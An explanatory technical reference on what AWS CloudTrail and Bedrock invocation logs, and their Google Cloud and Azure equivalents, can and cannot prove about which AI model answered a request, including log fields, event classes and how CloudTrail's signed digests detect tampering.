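# What cloud audit logs can and cannot show about which AI model ran

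## What would it take to show which model ran?

A cloud audit log is a provider's record of the calls that customers make to its services. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to other companies' AI models as well as computing and storage, calls its audit log CloudTrail. AWS offers it for auditing, governance and compliance, and customers can use it to find out who took which action, on what resource and when. Customers reach AI models through the same kind of call as any other service, so the log can contain entries that name a model. Sometimes those entries are the only record anyone can produce of which model did a piece of work.

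Suppose an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that it tested model M on 30 May 2026, and a reader doubts it. The evaluator kept no transcripts, and its only evidence is the CloudTrail entries for its calls. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* includes a sample entry, timed at 14:32:11 UTC on 30 May 2026, that can stand in for the evaluator's. The sample lists the model as "anthropic.claude-opus-4-7", which is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the field for the service's response is empty.

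What may the reader conclude? Spelled out, the evaluator's case has three premises:

1. On 30 May the evaluator's account sent requests that asked for M.
2. M answered the requests that asked for M.
3. The results in the report come from those answers.

The entries are good evidence for premise 1. They give very little support for premise 3, because the sample entry contains neither the question nor the answer. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models, has a separate invocation log that can hold both, but this evaluator never enabled it. AWS's *Model invocation logging* explains that the customer has to set up a place to store the log and then turn it on. Readers are likely to assume premise 2 without noticing, but nothing in the entry supports it. It may well be true, and people are probably right to assume it for most purposes, but that assumption depends on trusting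 the provider.

### From request to answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. During inference, a machine uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The serving stack is the software that does this, the chips it runs on, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and settings such as the rule for picking tokens. One model can run on several serving stacks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes Claude models running on three families of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own adjustments.

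The customer sees none of this. The customer's program makes an interface call, which is a structured message to the provider's network address with the name of a model and some text in it, and text comes back. In between, roughly the following happens:

1. The customer's program names a model identifier in its request.
2. The provider's routing software picks a group of servers to take the request.
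3. Those servers use the weights that the provider has loaded into their memory.
4. The servers compute an answer from the customer's text and from any hidden instructions that the provider adds to it.
5. The service returns the answer, perhaps after a filter has checked it.

CloudTrail records step 1. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each event in the log represents a single request. In the sample entry, the model's name is one of the request's parameters, copied from what the customer's program asked for. For some streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece, AWS also writes a second entry at step 5. In AWS's example, which had 18,694 tokens in and 356 tokens out, one Region (a geographical group of data centres) recorded the call and another did the inference. Such an entry shows that something ran, where it ran and how much text it produced, but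 it still identifies the model by name, as an address in AWS's catalogue.

Steps 2 to 4 take place outside the evaluator's AWS account. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* defines an event as the record of an activity in an AWS account, and the evaluator's log covers the evaluator's own account. AWS's *Data protection* says that each Region has one "Model Deployment Account" per model provider, that the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and that Bedrock copies the provider's inference software into them. Anthropic has no access to these accounts, to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. Only AWS could look up the requests of 30 May, so the evaluator cannot settle the doubt by asking Anthropic.

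### What counts as the same model

Premise 2 is also vague, because "M answered" could mean at least four things. In the weakest sense, a service answered under M's name. A stronger sense requires that the service used M's weights, a third also requires the same numerical precision, and the strongest adds the same system prompt (the provider's or developer's standing instructions to the model) and the same filters.

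A model name can refer to more than one set of weights, and products with different names can run the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. An evaluator measuring what those weights can do in biology could get a refusal from Fable and an answer from Mythos. Anthropic evidently thinks the difference matters, since it notes throughout the card which of the two it evaluated.

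One name can also cover different weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list what a provider might serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with further training, or a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and often time. People can reasonably disagree about whether a quantized copy of M is still M. It keeps much of the original's ability and gives its answers slightly different probabilities, but the stored numbers are different, so the two files will not match.

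Numerical precision can change a model's answers even when its name and stored weights stay the same. Anthropic traced one such fault to the compiler for Google's TPU chips. Its models compute next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of those operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token then disagreed, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

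Some recent proposals would provide evidence of which model ran in the strictest sense. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) sketches an attestation, a hardware-backed statement about the software a machine has loaded, with separate entries for the weights, the rules that steer or filter output, the settings for picking tokens and the serving code. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a model identifier that, unlike the string "anthropic.claude-opus-4-7" alone, would commit the provider to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and a sampling rule.

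The evidence an evaluator needs depends on what it claims. If the report is about what M can do, the evaluator needs to show at least that M's weights ran, and should mention any safeguards that interfered. If the report is about what the public gets when using M, the evaluator also needs evidence of the system prompt and filters, because they are part of what is being tested.

### Unaltered, complete and true

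To be good evidence, a record must be unaltered and complete, and it must have been correct when the system wrote it. These properties are independent, and most of the technical machinery around audit logs guards against alteration.

That machinery consists of hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. CloudTrail uses SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing "4-7" to "4-6" in the evaluator's log file would change its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A file of weights can be hashed too, but the sample CloudTrail entry contains no hash of any weights.

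A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the file and then publish a new hash to go with it. A signature closes that gap by binding the hash to a secret that only the signer holds. CloudTrail uses a scheme called RSA, which small numbers are enough to illustrate. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Say the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That remainder is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash:

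4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and 16³ mod 33 = 4.

If the forger's altered file has the hash 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. To produce a valid signature for 5, the forger needs the secret number 7. The forger can work out the 7 in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody can factor in practice. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.

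AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* claims that integrity validation makes it computationally infeasible to modify, delete or forge log files without detection. A sceptic can check the files independently by following AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, where the main steps are to verify a signature with AWS's public key and then recompute each log file's hash. The guarantee covers log files only from the time they are delivered. A signature shows that the key holder signed those exact bytes, but it doesn't show whether they describe what happened.

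The completeness of the log depends partly on the customer. Inference calls to bedrock-mantle, the network address in AWS's sample, are data events, which AWS charges for and does not log by default. Ordinary inference calls to Bedrock's other address, bedrock-runtime, are management events, which AWS does log by default. The log therefore includes all of the evaluator's bedrock-mantle calls only if it switched on data events before its tests began. If it did so at noon on 30 May, its calls from that morning left no entry. CloudTrail also covers only AWS, so if an evaluator tested a rival model elsewhere, those calls would not appear in the log.

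A log entry can be false even if nobody has tampered with it. *Bedrock Slip*, by the security company Sysdig, describes Bedrock calls with invalid parameters that used to leave an error code in CloudTrail. The last such entry Sysdig has is from 8 July 2024. After that date, the same kind of call still failed, but in the log it looked like a success. The practical harm was small. Defenders lost error messages that help them spot attackers probing which models they can reach, but Sysdig reports no exposure of customer data. The case is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the log as evidence, because a hash of a file containing such an entry would still verify.

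### Whom the evidence must convince, and whom it must guard against

How much proof is enough depends on who is doubting whom.

The mildest case is an honest provider that makes a mistake. The provider wants to know the truth as much as its customers do, so the evidence only has to guard against error. In August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to traffic balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%. A log entry with the caller, the time and the name of the model would look the same whichever servers took the request. Anthropic does not say that those servers held different weights, so premise 2, in the sense of "same weights", may have stayed true while the answers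 got worse. Better internal monitoring helps here, and the provider's own records are good evidence because nobody has a motive to falsify them.

That changes if the provider is serving a cheaper model to save money. Cai and colleagues point out that large models are expensive to run, so a provider can raise its margin by quietly substituting a cheaper one, and customers can't see the weights or the machines. They describe the incentive and ways to act on it, but they don't show that any large cloud provider does so. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. A customer can't check that statement against a log written by the provider or its business partner. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server-side logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. Signing the log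 doesn't solve this problem, because the provider holds the signing key.

There is firmer evidence of substitution by unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs" and 187 academic papers that had used them. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 (45.83%) failed a check that tries to recognise a model from its behaviour, and another 3 (12.5%) differed substantially from the official models. In the study, these checks count as supportive evidence rather than proof. But some of the 187 papers may well report results for a model that their authors never tested, and the authors may not know it.

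CloudTrail is most useful against a customer that misreports its own use, because AWS writes the entries and has no stake in the evaluator's report. The signatures matter here because the evaluator may keep the log files in its own storage and could otherwise edit them unnoticed. But the evaluator still controls the input. It chooses which data events to record and which files to hand over, and it can attach notes to its calls, which AWS copies into the log word for word. An evaluator could therefore deceive without forging anything. It could send trivial questions to M all afternoon, run the real tests on a cheaper model elsewhere, and present a log that was unaltered, accurate and complete for its AWS account. Premises 1 and 2 would then hold, but premise 3 would be false.

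The remaining danger is an intruder in the customer's account, and in this case it is the customer who needs convincing. Someone with stolen credentials can call models at the customer's expense, and the log will attribute the calls to the customer. In AWS's sample entry the caller used a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever has it, so the entry shows whose token it was but not who typed the request. Audit logs exist largely to help detect such intrusions. Amazon GuardDuty, a service that scans CloudTrail for suspicious activity, looks for patterns such as a user who logs in from a new location and removes Bedrock's guardrails, the filters that a customer can place around a model. An intruder who did that on 30 May would have changed what the evaluator was testing without changing M's name or weights.

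## What does the log record when a model is called?

AWS publishes a complete sample log entry for one call to a Bedrock model. The call is InvokeModel, the basic operation for sending an input to a model and receiving the output. In the sample, dated 11 October 2023, a user named "userxyz" requests Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. The evaluator's entry comes from bedrock-mantle, Bedrock's other endpoint (the network address that receives requests), but most of its fields are the same.

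The table lists the fields that matter for the evaluator's case. IAM, in the first row, is AWS's system of users and permissions.

| Field | Value in the sample | Where the value comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | IAM user "userxyz", account 111122223333 | AWS, from the credentials on the request | Whose credentials made the call |
| eventTime | 21:58:59 UTC, 11 October 2023 | The clock of the AWS machine that hosts the endpoint | When the request completed |
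| eventName | InvokeModel | The caller's choice of operation | What kind of call it was |
| awsRegion | us-west-2 | AWS | Which Region the caller addressed |
| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 | AWS, from the network connection | Where the call came from |
| userAgent | Boto3 1.28.62, Python 3.9.6, macOS, arm64 | The caller's software | What that software calls itself |
| requestParameters.modelId | stability.stable-diffusion-xl-v0 | The caller's request | Which model the caller asked for |
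| responseElements | null | Bedrock | Nothing about the answer |
| requestID | A placeholder | Bedrock | Which request the entry belongs to |
| eventID | A placeholder | CloudTrail | Which entry this is |
| tlsDetails | TLS 1.2, host bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com | The encrypted connection, and the host name the caller gave | Which endpoint the caller used |

AWS directly observes which credentials came with a request, when it arrived, which Region received it and what network address it came from. A customer can falsify those values only outside the log, for example by borrowing a colleague's key or connecting through a machine in another country.

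The customer's program writes both the user agent and the model identifier. A programmer can put anything in the user agent, but Bedrock has to act on the model identifier, so a made-up name should make the call fail. AWS's reference for CloudTrail records lists two fields, errorCode and errorMessage, that appear only when a call returns an error. An entry that names M and has no error code therefore supports the claim that the evaluator asked for M, and also suggests that AWS accepted the request. However, Sysdig found failed Bedrock calls that left no error code, which weakens the second inference, and AWS could accept a request for M without running M.

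AWS says the responseElements field can be null either because the call only reads data or because the action returns no response elements. The sample has readOnly set to false, so the second reason must apply. A successful call to an image generator still returns an image, so the null means only that Bedrock passed none of the response to CloudTrail. The entry would be the same whatever the image showed and whichever model generated it.

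AWS services normally return a request ID to the caller along with the answer, so an evaluator that saves the ID with each transcript can later match transcripts to log entries. That would have helped with premise 3, that the results in the report came from those calls. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's matching, because the log entry contains nothing from the transcript that they could compare.

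### Which calls leave an entry

Management events are meant to cover operations on a customer's resources, such as creating or deleting a server. Data events cover activity within a resource, such as reading a file, and can be very numerous. AWS classifies a model call by the operation the caller uses and the address the call goes to, although one would expect every such call to be a data event.

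| Route | Calls | Class of event | On by default? | What identifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, bedrock-runtime | InvokeModel, Converse and their streaming versions | Management | Yes | The name in the request |
| Bedrock, bedrock-runtime | Two-way streaming and asynchronous calls | Data | No | A model or asynchronous call as the resource |
| Bedrock Agents | InvokeAgent | Data | No | The alias of the customer's agent |
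| Bedrock, bedrock-mantle | CreateInference | Data | No | The name in the request, if the caller gave one |
| SageMaker | InvokeEndpoint | Data | No | Only the address of the customer's endpoint |

(A Bedrock agent is a program that a customer configures to call models and tools in several steps. Converse is a newer alternative to InvokeModel, with one message format for all models.)

A customer can keep an ongoing record by setting up a trail, which is a standing instruction to deliver log files to the customer's storage. Without a trail, the customer can still look up the past 90 days of management events for each Region in the CloudTrail console. Data events never appear there. So an evaluator that had tested M through bedrock-runtime on 30 May without setting anything up could have looked up those calls until about 28 August. It would not have found any calls made through bedrock-mantle.

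Although the two endpoints log calls differently, AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that both use the same underlying inference engine, and that the name bedrock-mantle identifies only the entry point. The endpoint name in the log therefore doesn't show which serving software handled a request. AWS now recommends bedrock-runtime for most new applications, so these logging gaps may become rarer, but customers still need bedrock-mantle for some features, such as web search and long background jobs.

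A search of the log for calls to M can miss real calls, and it can also return entries for requests in which M produced nothing. Entries from bedrock-mantle have a different event source, "bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com", so a search for "bedrock.amazonaws.com" misses all of them. AWS's page on bedrock-mantle also lists the operations GetModel, which looks up a model in the catalogue, and CountTokens, which reports the length of a prompt. Both include the model's name in the request parameters. GetModel is a management event, so even an evaluator that never switched on data events could have an entry from 30 May that names M only because its software checked that M was available.

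The parameters that AWS logs for CreateInference depend on the request's format. For OpenAI's Chat Completions format, they are the model, whether to stream the answer, the service tier and any metadata the caller attaches. For Anthropic's Messages format, AWS lists the model, the streaming flag and the maximum number of tokens in the answer. Neither list includes the prompt, the system prompt or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. If the evaluator reports that it ran M at temperature zero, nobody can check that from the log.

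In the sample entry for bedrock-mantle, the model's name appears only in the request parameters. The list of resources contains a project, which is the customer's own grouping of work, but no model. AWS's *Responses API* describes a format for conversations of several turns, in which a request to bedrock-mantle can refer to the previous response and inherit its model instead of naming one. AWS does not document what the entry's model field contains in that case. If it is blank, the reader has to follow the chain of responses back to a request that named a model. On bedrock-runtime, every request must name a model because AWS checks permissions against it.

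Amazon SageMaker AI lets AWS customers run their own models on rented machines. The customer creates a named endpoint and sends requests to it with InvokeEndpoint. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether CloudTrail can log these calls. *Logging and Monitoring*, in the SageMaker guide, ends with a note that CloudTrail does not monitor calls to InvokeEndpoint. However, AWS's page on SageMaker and CloudTrail lists InvokeEndpoint among the data events that customers can choose to log, and gives the settings for doing so.

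The second page is more credible because it is much more specific, its examples include entries from July 2026, and the first page refers readers to it for more information. The note on the first page used to be correct. When AWS (2018) announced CloudTrail support for SageMaker, it warned that CloudTrail did not record InvokeEndpoint, and presumably nobody removed the note when that changed.

Even with data events on, an InvokeEndpoint entry contains little useful information, because AWS does not log the request parameters. For some newer SageMaker calls, such as one that samples answers from a model during training, AWS's examples do show parameters, but with the text "HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS" in place of the request body. An InvokeEndpoint entry can identify the endpoint, but the customer chose its name, so an endpoint named "llama-70b" could be running any model that its owner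 loaded. To find out which, a reader would need the records of how the customer set up the endpoint, which this reference covers later.

### Extra entries for streams and filters

An ordinary entry describes a request. Bedrock also produces two kinds of entry that contain something about what happened afterwards.

For some streamed answers, AWS writes a second log entry, called the stream-completion event. AWS can't include the token counts in the first entry because they aren't known until the stream ends. The stream-completion event has no request parameters, so the model appears only in its list of resources. If the customer named an inference profile (a name that lets AWS choose among Regions), inference can run in a different Region from the one that received the call.

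In AWS's example, us-west-2 recorded the call and inference ran in us-east-1. The model's address in the list of resources, "arn:aws:bedrock:us-west-2::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-4-7", contains the Region that recorded the call. This suggests that Bedrock builds the address from the request, since an address reported by the machine that ran the model would probably contain us-east-1. However, this is only one example, and AWS wrote it by hand for its documentation.

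Readers can still use the token counts to catch some false claims. AWS's example has 356 output tokens, or roughly 270 English words. If the evaluator published a ten-page essay as the transcript for that request, readers would know something was wrong. But AWS describes these events only for the two streaming calls on bedrock-runtime. The evaluator's sample entry has its streaming flag set to true, but it comes from bedrock-mantle, so the evaluator may not have any token counts to show.

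These extra events also complicate the simple job of counting calls. Say an evaluator reports 1,000 tests, each of them one streamed call:

- A trail that records only management events receives two entries per call, so 2,000 in all.
- A trail that also records Bedrock's data events receives a data-event copy of each, so 4,000.

AWS advises counting only entries whose event type is AwsApiCall, which excludes stream-completion events. A stream-completion event otherwise has the same event name, caller, address and user agent as its call, and its parentRequestId field contains that call's request ID. Counting this way gives the correct total of 1,000 in the first case. In the second case it gives 2,000, so the reader must also use the event category to exclude the copies.

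The other kind of entry records what a guardrail did. These entries are data events named ApplyGuardrail, and customers have to turn them on. Unusually, their responseElements field is not empty. In AWS's example, dated 20 August 2026, the guardrail blocked input text as violent, with high confidence, and also blocked an email address. Such entries help an evaluator tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter stopped it. When more than one guardrail applies, such as one that the caller named and another that the caller's organisation enforces, the entry includes each guardrail's assessment but doesn't identify which guardrail made it. AWS warns that the order of the assessments can't be used to match them to guardrails.

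### Gaps and late corrections

CloudTrail limits the size of each field. It cuts off the user agent, error code, error message and request ID at 1 KB each. If the request parameters, response elements or serviceEventDetails field exceeds 100 KB, CloudTrail omits that field's entire content. The serviceEventDetails field contains the token counts for a stream-completion event. CloudTrail also omits the content of a field for additional data if it exceeds 28 KB.

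The 100 KB limit should rarely matter for model calls, because Bedrock doesn't put prompts, which can easily exceed it, in the request parameters. The only item in AWS's lists that could grow long is the metadata that callers attach on bedrock-mantle. If that metadata exceeded 100 KB, the entry would lose both the metadata and the model's name. AWS does not say whether bedrock-mantle accepts that much, and it may well not.

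Entries can also arrive late or turn out to be wrong. CloudTrail's addendum field covers these cases and gives one of three reasons. Delivery may have been delayed by heavy network traffic, a connection problem or a fault in CloudTrail. A field in the original entry may have been missing or incorrect. Or the service that should have reported the event may have had an outage, which AWS describes as exceptionally rare. For a missing or incorrect field, the addendum also lists the fields it updates and gives the original event's ID, so a reader can find the entry to correct.

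Because CloudTrail can correct an entry days later, anyone who receives log files from someone else should also ask for the files from some days after the tests. If the entry for a call on 30 May had a wrong value and CloudTrail supplied the right one on 2 June, a reader with only the 30 May files would see the wrong value and have no hint that a correction existed. It would also be wise to ask for the complete files and sort the entries by time, since AWS notes that the entries in a log file are in no particular order.

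### The log that keeps prompts and answers

For premise 3, an evaluator needs a record of M's answers. Bedrock's model invocation log is the obvious candidate, because it stores prompts and answers once a customer turns it on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that the customer turns on logging for one Region at a time and picks a destination in the same account and Region: Amazon S3, which stores files, or CloudWatch Logs, which stores searchable log messages. The customer also chooses which kinds of data to keep: text, images, video and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

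Each entry contains the time, the account, the Region, the caller, a request ID, the operation, the model, the input, the output and the token counts. The entry can hold up to 100 KB each of input and output, or about 17,000 English words each. Longer inputs and outputs go to S3 as separate files, with a reference in the entry. On long tasks, one request can include everything the model has done so far, so an evaluator testing a model on such tasks should not rely on CloudWatch Logs alone.

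This log is much better evidence than CloudTrail for premise 3. AWS itself records the prompts and answers, and a reader can compare them with the report's results. However, Bedrock delivers the log to storage that the customer controls, and AWS's page does not describe a signature on it, whereas CloudTrail can deliver signed digests of its log files.

Enabling invocation logging would not have recorded our evaluator's calls, because it works only for calls through bedrock-runtime and the evaluator used bedrock-mantle. AWS documented this limit in June 2026, and its September 2026 documentation still states that the log does not currently capture calls through bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Monitor the bedrock-mantle endpoint* mentions only CloudTrail and the running totals and averages in CloudWatch metrics. To have a record of M's answers, the evaluator would have had to save them itself or use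 bedrock-runtime with logging enabled.

Requests in the Responses format are a partial exception. Unless the caller opts out, AWS keeps the input and output of each request for 30 days so that the conversation can continue. The customer can retrieve them by ID during that time. If the evaluator had used this format on 30 May, AWS would have held a copy of its questions and M's answers until 29 June. An evaluator that expects doubts could retrieve the stored copies in front of a witness before they expire.

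The modelId field in the invocation log appears to record the identifier the caller requested, rather than the model Bedrock ran. AWS defines the field as the model ID or inference profile ID used for the invocation. An inference profile is a name that the caller puts in a request and has no weights of its own, so a field that identified what ran would never need to contain one. AWS states that Bedrock fills in every field automatically except requestMetadata, which holds tags supplied by the caller, but this doesn't establish that modelId identifies the model that ran.

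Most likely, Bedrock copies modelId from the request it accepted. AWS doesn't mention, in its description of the log, any step in which the serving machine reports which weights it has loaded. Some models can only be called through a profile. For example, callers must name a profile such as "us.openai.gpt-5.6-sol" to reach OpenAI's closed GPT models in the Responses format on bedrock-runtime, so the log presumably contains that profile name.

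With this log, an evaluator could support premise 3 well and premise 1 better than with CloudTrail alone. The log would add no support for premise 2, that M produced the responses to requests that specified M.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud sells access to models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its closest equivalent to a CloudTrail inference entry is an entry in its Data Access audit logs, which are off until the customer enables them. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, these entries contain the name of the operation, the model or endpoint the caller addressed, and the caller's identity and network address. They do not contain prompts or answers.

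How well an entry identifies the caller depends on how the caller authenticated. The entry names the individual if they used ordinary user credentials, but Google attributes every request made with a standard API key to the one service account bound to that key, however many people share it. Requests in "express mode", a simplified way of calling models, generate no audit entries that the customer can see.

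Google has a separate feature, request-response logging, that stores full prompts and answers in a database. It samples requests, so it can miss some, and it does not record who made them. AWS's invocation log records the caller and the answer in one entry, but a Google customer has to match two logs to connect a caller with an answer, and cannot do so if the request was not sampled.

Google's lists of loggable calls also differ, either because they changed over time or because Google didn't update them together. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* listed only four operations that run a model, all on endpoints that customers set up. The other page's list is much longer and includes generateContent, the usual way to call a Gemini model. As in the SageMaker case, a reader should check what the provider was able to log at the time before concluding from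 an empty log that nobody called a model.

Microsoft's Azure calls the equivalent records resource logs. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says that Azure generates them automatically, but customers must route them to its monitoring service to save or query them. An evaluator that did not set up the routing would therefore have no saved logs to show. For hosted models, Microsoft lists four categories of log, including one for audit logs and one called "Request and Response Logs". Despite that name, the default logging for Microsoft's model service includes neither the inputs nor the outputs, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration* by Elastic, which sells log-analysis software. To log those, a customer has to put another Azure product, API Management, between its programs and the model.

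An answer on Microsoft's support forum suggests filtering the request and response logs by the model or deployment field. A deployment is the customer's own copy of a catalogue entry, under a name the customer picks. If a log contains only the deployment's name, the reader needs another record to identify the model, as with a SageMaker endpoint.

### What no field contains

CloudTrail's format allows new fields, so AWS could one day add better evidence of what ran. AWS's InvokeModel sample uses version 1.08 of the format, and the current version is 1.11. None of the following currently appears in the fields that AWS documents for inference calls, in either CloudTrail or the invocation log, or in the fields in Google's comparison of its own logs.

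- A hash of the weights. The nearest thing is the model identifier, and one name can cover different weights.

- The numerical precision of the arithmetic. No documented field comes close to this one.

- The version of the serving software. Two version numbers in the InvokeModel sample could mislead a hasty reader. The event version, 1.08, refers to the format of the log, and "Boto3/1.28.62" refers to the library on the customer's computer.

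- The hardware that ran the model. The sample does mention a type of chip, arm64, but it is the chip in the caller's Mac. A stream-completion event narrows inference down to a Region, but not to a kind of chip.

- A link from the output to the computation. The invocation log has the prompt, the answer and the model's name in one entry. AWS writes them side by side, and a reader who doubts that those weights turned that prompt into that answer has nothing in the entry to test.

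## What do the log's digital signatures prove?

CloudTrail's integrity validation lets a reader check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since AWS delivered it. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the feature is on by default for trails that a customer creates in AWS's web console, and the first results arrive after about an hour. An evaluator that created its trail with a script should check whether validation is on.

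### How CloudTrail signs its files

CloudTrail signs a list of hashes once an hour instead of signing each log file. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* calls this list a digest file. The process has five steps:

1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of each log file that it delivers to the customer's storage.
2. Every hour, it writes a digest listing the log files it delivered in that hour and their hashes. The digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest.
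3. It joins four items into one string: the digest's end time, its storage location, its hash and the previous digest's signature.
4. It hashes the string and signs the result with RSA, using a private key that is unique to the Region.
5. It attaches the signature to the digest as metadata, and the next digest will contain a copy.

Suppose CloudTrail delivers two log files in the hour ending at 15:00 on 30 May. File A contains the evaluator's request of 14:32:11, and file B contains some later requests. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses 21 for A's hash and 8 for B's. The digest lists both hashes. The string from step 3 has the hash 4, and AWS uses the small RSA numbers from earlier, where 33 and 3 are public and 7 is secret. AWS's signature is then 16, and the digest for 16:00 repeats this signature.

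To check the files, a reader rebuilds the string, confirms that 16³ mod 33 is 4, hashes A and B, and compares the results with 21 and 8. The reader then repeats these steps for each earlier digest, from newest to oldest. AWS's validate-logs command automates the process.

| What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone changes "4-7" to "4-6" in file A after delivery | A's hash is no longer 21, so it doesn't match the digest |
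| The same person also writes A's new hash into the digest | The string's hash becomes 5, but the signature still gives 4 |
| Someone deletes A | The digest lists a file that is missing |
| Someone deletes the 15:00 digest | The 16:00 digest refers to a digest that is missing |
| Someone adds an invented file C | Every check passes, but no digest lists C |
| AWS writes the wrong model identifier in A before hashing it | Every check passes |

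AWS warns that its validate-logs command checks only the log files that a digest lists, and by default the command prints only failures and a summary. A folder containing a fabricated file could therefore produce a clean report. The reader can check for one by running the command in verbose mode and looking in the output for the name of the file that contains the evaluator's entry.

The summary can mislead too. AWS's sample report ends with "63/63 log files valid" even though one of its 23 digests failed. When a digest fails, the command can't check the log files listed in that digest, and the count of 63 seems to leave those files out.

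### Unaltered since delivery

Validation gives strong evidence that the log files haven't changed since CloudTrail delivered them, but it is harder to do once the files have left the evaluator's storage. The validate-logs command requires a connection to AWS and permission to read the location where CloudTrail first delivered the files, and it can't validate files on a local disk. A reader who receives copies needs other software, and AWS publishes the method and sample code for writing it.

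That reader should also ask for at least one digest from after the hour in question. A digest's signature is stored as metadata in Amazon S3 and is not in the downloaded file, but the next digest contains a copy. The reader also needs the public keys for the period, which come from AWS. Each key in AWS's sample is valid for 30 days, so it would be wise to save the keys with the logs.

According to AWS, a validated log lets a customer assert positively not only that the file is unchanged but also that particular credentials performed specific activity. Strictly, the signature shows only that AWS recorded the activity. Concluding that the activity happened as recorded requires trust in AWS's accuracy and honesty. This takes little trust for credentials, because AWS checks them on every request, but much more for the model, because the entry names only the model the caller asked for.

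### Complete, within limits

The digests also give some evidence that no files are missing. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, and that digest lists no log files. If the evaluator deleted every file from one afternoon, including the digests, the next surviving digest would still refer to a deleted one.

Turning validation off leaves a visible gap. In AWS's example, a customer turns it off at noon on 2 January and back on at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files it delivered in between, and the first new digest doesn't refer to an earlier one. A reader can see that eight days are unprotected, but can't tell what happened during them. The chain also breaks if the customer stops logging or deletes the trail.

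Some breaks in the chain have innocent causes. Wrong permissions on the customer's storage or an AWS outage can block delivery of digests. CloudTrail tries to redeliver missing digests once the problem is fixed, but they can arrive out of order, so the chain may look broken for a while. If processing delays keep a log file out of its original digest, CloudTrail lists it later in a "backfill" digest, which belongs to a separate chain. When a check finds a break, it is worth repeating the check some days later before accusing anyone of tampering.

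Even an unbroken chain covers only the files that CloudTrail delivered. Their contents depend first on which events the customer chose to record. Suppose the evaluator never switched on data events and made 500 calls through bedrock-mantle in an hour when nothing else happened in its account. The digest for that hour would be empty and valid, just as if there had been no calls.

Whether a request appears in the log also depends on what Bedrock reports to CloudTrail and whether the request reaches AWS. Sysdig found that the caller's software rejects some invalid requests before sending them, so they leave no entry. An evaluator could therefore count more failed attempts than the log shows, even if no one is dishonest.

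### True

Validation does not bear on whether an entry is true. If Bedrock reports the wrong model identifier, CloudTrail signs the wrong identifier.

Sysdig found a real example of misleading entries in 2024, when missing error codes made some failed Bedrock calls look successful for about a month. The missing codes affected the recorded outcome of the calls, not the recorded model. Sysdig noticed the problem on 16 July and told AWS the next day. By Sysdig's account, AWS confirmed it on 22 July, said it would change Bedrock's logging code, and reported a fix on 9 August. Sysdig confirmed the fix on 22 August.

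Sysdig also asked about a possible difference in how calls from two of AWS's own programs appeared in the log. In November, AWS's engineers replied that this behaviour was intended but not yet documented.

Our evaluator made its calls in May 2026, long after the fix, so this episode gives little reason to doubt the log entries for those calls. I would be more careful with a log from July or August 2024, because Sysdig does not mention any correction of the entries Bedrock had already produced.

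Sysdig could find the fault because it sent the requests itself and could compare the errors it received with the log, which didn't contain them. The evaluator can check its own log's record of errors, times and credentials in the same way, but not its record of the model, because it never directly observes which weights produced an answer.

### What the signatures are good for

The signatures are strong evidence that an evaluator has not edited its own records. If it tested a cheaper model on Bedrock and wanted the log to name M, it would have to change the entries without AWS's private key. The same is true if it ran the tests in June and wanted the entries dated May. If it ran a test five times and published only the best result, it could not remove the other four runs from the log without leaving a gap, although the log would show only the calls and not their results.

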